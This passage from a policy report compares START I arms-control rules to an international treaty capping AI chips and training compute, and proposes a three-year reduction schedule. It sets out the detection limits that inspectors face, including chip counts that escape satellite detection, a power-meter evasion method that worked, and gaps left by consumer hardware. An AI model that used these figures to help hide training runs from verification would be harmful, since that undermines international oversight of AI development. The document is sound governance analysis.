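START I required each side to meet its interim limits by a set month "and thereafter". The same wording in a chip treaty would keep each compute ceiling in force until a lower one replaced it, even if governments were deadlocked over the next step. START I set no overall ceiling for the first 36 months, which did little harm because both arsenals were already shrinking. But computing capacity is growing, and if it doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, 36 months without a ceiling would let the stock grow 64-fold (calculated). A chip treaty would therefore have to start by freezing each country's capacity at the level it first registered.

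A falling cap on training runs would also need a rule for runs that are under way when the cap drops. START I specified when a new missile silo began to count toward its limits, and a compute treaty could similarly require a run to finish before the drop or fit under the lower cap. Without such a rule, developers could start large runs the day before each drop and continue them for months.

Equal limits were workable in START I because the two sides began close together. In 1990 the Soviet Union had 11 percent more delivery vehicles than the United States. The gap in chips is probably much wider. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, with 1.12 million attributed to China. If American companies own even half of the total, the United States has nine times as many as China (calculated). China's true number is uncertain, though. Scher and colleagues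 think smugglers have probably brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s.

An equal ceiling at China's level would then require the United States to give up almost 90 percent of its chips, while a ceiling at the US level would let China's stock grow ninefold. That growth could make the agreement less stable. In Gan's illustrative model, a country six months behind a leader that has halted catches up in 12 months, or in 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Equal percentage cuts, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would avoid both problems but preserve China's disadvantage, which China might reject.

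A cap on the compute used in each training run sets the same limit for every developer, but the country with more chips keeps an advantage because it can carry out more runs at once.

The yearly minimum for heavy missiles is harder to apply to chips, because it isn't obvious which chips are the most worrying. The largest clusters could be used to break the cap fastest, but they are also the easiest to watch. Scher and colleagues want to move chips in clusters of under 1,000 to fewer, larger sites, so a quota for closing large sites would work against their plan. A better target might be chips that can still train large models, wherever they are.

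Governments could destroy those chips or convert them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes changes to chip software, security and licensing that would leave a chip useful only for inference (running finished models). But it notes that developers could probably adapt today's specialized inference chips for training with some effort. The Soviet promise on heavy missiles ruled out conversion because of a similar worry. A yearly minimum for chips should therefore count only destroyed chips. It should also be cumulative, because Russia stayed ahead of its overall schedule while missing the yearly minimum, and nobody seems to have objected.

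START I's data exchange is the part best suited to a compute cap. Scher and colleagues propose that governments update their chip registers every 90 days, twice as often as under START I, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, much as START I counted an empty launcher as loaded. Both counting rules stop a government from lowering its total by making a claim nobody can check. Companies might object to giving rivals the layout of their data centres. START I offers a partial solution, because its parties exchanged site diagrams and coordinates under a separate agreement that remained classified, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*.

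A cap on training runs needs earlier reporting than a limit on missiles. Declarations every six months could show that a country still had too many missiles while there was time to remove them, but a developer cannot undo a finished training run. The 2025 draft therefore requires a report before the run begins, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP the run will use.

### What inspectors could detect

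START I's inspectors had less to watch over time, because fewer missiles remained and both sides closed bases. A few hidden missiles would also have mattered little beside thousands of declared warheads. A falling cap on training runs would give inspectors more to watch, because each reduction would leave more people with enough compute to violate it. A single hidden run could also produce the model that the cap was meant to prevent.

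If a chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed, a thousand chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days, and ten reach 10²² FLOP in the same time. At 2025 prices, the thousand chips would cost about $31 million and the ten about $310,000 (calculated from MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16). Some companies and universities could afford a thousand chips, and a great many more could afford ten. Scher and colleagues give times about 2.5 times shorter because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic.

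The next table combines the same calculation with what Koopmanschap and Barten conclude about finding a site from outside.

| Cap | Chips that reach it in 29 days | How visible is the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 10²³ FLOP | 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 10²² FLOP | 10 | Smaller than any site they assess |

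Cooling equipment makes large sites easier to spot. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling towers or water-cooled plant, which look odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A computer program that looks for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But a government that tried to conceal a site might hide one with 10,000 chips or more.

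The starting cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaties is already below the level at which outsiders could reliably find a violator. An operator willing to wait a year would need only about 80 chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (calculated). Electricity records would help less at that scale, because perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, as much as 100 H100s use, compared with 335 to 1,325 that use more than 10 megawatts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because uranium emits radiation.

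Under a lower cap, checking chips that inspectors already know about becomes more expensive but not much less reliable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. When the operator did not try to hide, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Only one of eight ways to hide worked well, and over a full day the method still detected at least 87 percent of the runs that used it. Hiding also roughly doubled the compute needed in small-scale tests, and more than tripled it in the worst case.

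These results are promising for telling training from inference, but they come from simulations, and a cap requires measuring how much training took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calls it an open question how tightly outside sensors can limit the amount of hidden computing. Inspectors would probably need to combine several methods, such as cameras, network measurements and repeat runs of declared work.

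New chips are easier to track than hidden ones. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). If inspectors can track every chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins. That search would be difficult, because Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for after investigators traced the owners they could. That is enough for a thousand hidden clusters of 1,000 chips.

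### What a government could undo

A treaty limit gives less protection if a government can quickly reverse what it did to comply. Under START I, a government that had blown up a silo would have needed years to build another, but it could have put stored warheads back on missiles much sooner.

Chips in a warehouse are like the stored warheads, because their owner can plug them in again. Destroyed chips are more like destroyed silos, provided that the treaty also limits production. Otherwise, a country could destroy a million chips and order a million better ones. Scher and colleagues would let their Executive Council set a yearly maximum for new AI chips, enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth. They think that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the factories, it might take a country a decade or more to rebuild what it would need to train a superintelligence.

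Chips also have working lives of only a few years, so a country could meet a falling ceiling partly by not replacing old ones. Russia's missile force shrank in a similar way under START I as its missiles wore out, but Russia would have lost most of those missiles even without the treaty. Even a freeze on chips would be a deep commitment in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because the chip stock is growing quickly and a freeze would keep it well below what governments and companies would otherwise build.

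Governments cannot reliably take back trained models or published methods, which have no real counterpart in the START treaties. This makes a falling cap less stable than a falling warhead limit. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and the cap falls by the same factor each year for three years. A government that then left the treaty and trained at the original cap would get 27 times the effective compute that the cap first allowed (calculated). A government that left START I could rebuild its old force, but without a comparable gain in the power of its weapons.

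The temptation to leave therefore grows each time the cap falls. Scher and colleagues suggest ways to make leaving harder, though their draft does not require them. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters, or new chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. The START treaties had nothing comparable, and military planners would worry about what else the other side could switch off.

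### Who sets the later steps?

START I's negotiators fixed every ceiling before signature, so a government could block a later step only by persuading the others to amend the treaty, by violating it or by withdrawing. That certainty is useful for a cap on chips, because companies order data centres years ahead and inspectors can count chips. It is less useful for a cap on training runs, since nobody knows how fast training methods will improve and estimates differ widely.

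A formula could lower the cap without a vote as measured training efficiency rises. The agency in the 2025 draft would be able to test models trained within the limits, and the treaty could divide the cap by the efficiency gain since the last test. A government could still stall by disputing the tests. START I had less of this trouble because it fixed the number of warheads counted for each missile of a given type, whereas the efficiency gain has no agreed definition. The formula would need a fallback value for when governments could not agree on the measurement.

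A technical body could respond faster to a sudden advance, but its emergency cut would lapse after 30 days unless both powers (in the 2025 draft) or a council majority (in the earlier version) approved it. Neither arrangement is ideal for a cap that has to keep falling, because the cap stays where it is if no one acts.

The treaty could make the cap fall by a set amount on each date by default, unless both powers agreed to hold it, so neither government could stop a reduction alone. MIRI's two drafts have different defaults for individual training runs. In the earlier version, If Anyone Builds It, a developer could go ahead with a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if the agency did not reply within 30 days, unless the agency took more time. The later draft requires written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors.

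A cap that falls in fixed steps would also need a way to handle entirely new training methods. START I let either party take a dispute about a new kind of strategic weapon to a joint commission, but according to the US analysis, the country that had built the weapon could deploy it without waiting for an answer. The same rule would be risky for training methods, because a new one could make the cap obsolete within one run. Scher and colleagues reverse the burden by limiting training runs above 10²² FLOP to methods on an approved list.

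### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an illustration, and no government or researcher is known to have proposed it. It sets yearly phases for chips and automatically lowers the cap on training runs every six months. All dates are counted from entry into force, so a delay in ratification would push them all back equally.

| Month | Ceiling on each country's chips, as a share of its first register | Cap on each run, in FLOP | Chips that reach the cap in 29 days |
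|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no ceiling yet | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 6 | 100% | 5.0 × 10²³ | 500 |
| 12 | 80% | 2.5 × 10²³ | 250 |
| 18 | 80% | 1.3 × 10²³ | 125 |
| 24 | 64% | 6.3 × 10²² | 63 |
| 30 | 64% | 3.1 × 10²² | 31 |
| 36 | 51% | 1.6 × 10²² | 16 |

Month 4 comes from the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for registration. After that, the chip ceiling falls each year by a fifth of its current level. The register would measure chips in H100-equivalents, so that a country could not replace ten old chips with ten much faster ones. The treaty would also have to halt new installations from the day it took effect, to stop governments from adding chips before the first count.

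Each country would have to destroy at least a tenth of its original stock in each of the three years, with credit for going faster. It could meet the rest of each cut by converting chips to inference. Converted chips would stay on a separate register, and inspectors would keep checking them. A country that could not destroy its chips in time could switch them off by the deadline, under inspection, and destroy them within a year. The START II letters of 1997 similarly let the parties disable missiles first and eliminate them later.

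The cap on runs would halve every six months, slightly faster than the most widely cited estimate of progress in training methods. The United States and China could skip a halving only if both agreed, for example because tests showed that a ban on research was working. After a sudden advance, the agency could order an extra halving that would last 30 days unless both governments approved making it permanent.

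The steps end at month 36 because 16 chips could then reach the cap in a month, and 16 H100s is the largest cluster that the 2025 draft leaves unmonitored. MIRI itself doubts that inspectors can reliably monitor clusters that small. There is a precedent in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which, as Scher and colleagues point out, left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. Before month 36, the governments would have to decide whether to rely on research restrictions after that or accept much more intrusive checks.

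### Objections to the schedule

The halving rate could easily be wrong. The schedule cuts the cap by a factor of 64 in three years. If methods improve threefold a year, permitted effective compute ends at 42 percent of its starting level, which bans some harmless work. If they improve tenfold a year, it ends almost 16 times higher than it started (both figures are calculated for this report). A fixed cap would still be worse at holding capability steady, because effective compute would rise 27-fold at the first rate and 1,000-fold at the second. Governments could also correct the rate at each twice-yearly step, although either power could block a correction.

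The later steps would bind only honest developers, because someone with a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could train at 10²⁴ FLOP under any cap. Lowering the cap would still reduce the number of people who can openly train models of a given capability. With a fixed cap, every permitted developer could eventually train a model that was out of reach when the treaty began. Lowering the cap does nothing to find hidden clusters, which remain the weakest point of the schedule.

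A more damaging criticism of the chip phases is that cuts of START I's size would hardly slow a breakout, meaning an open dash to train a banned model. A country with a million chips could in theory use them all to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the starting cap, in 2.9 days. With 51 percent of the chips left, the run would take 5.7 days. It would take at least a year only if the country kept no more than about 8,000 chips. These figures all use the chip speed assumed above.

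The ceiling does more by stopping growth. If the stock instead doubled every six months, then after three years the country could finish that run in just over an hour. A chip schedule modelled on START I would therefore keep the warning time from shrinking, but the warning time would still be short. Governments that wanted months of warning would have to remove nearly all of their large clusters, which would greatly harm existing AI services, or rely on devices that could disable chips remotely.

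Consumer computers are another possible gap in the schedule, which leaves them out, as do Koopmanschap and Barten in their analysis. The problem also comes up in Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, Plan A suggests a trading system for limited permits, chips redesigned so that they cannot train AI, or both. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that no government could secretly enlist 5 to 10 percent of the world's computers, the share it assumes a violation would need. That argument would not hold for a cap near 10²² FLOP, because far fewer home computers could reach it if their owners found an efficient way to link them.

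Finally, the checks might not be ready when the treaty took effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, quotes the researcher Mauricio Baker's view that "with certain preparations" verification could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control. The condition matters because Scher and colleagues expect that secure monitoring devices inside chips would take another two to five years to develop, and fitting them to existing chips could take one or two more. For most or all of the schedule's three years, the treaty would therefore depend on inspectors inside the data centres, and on each government's willingness to admit the other's.
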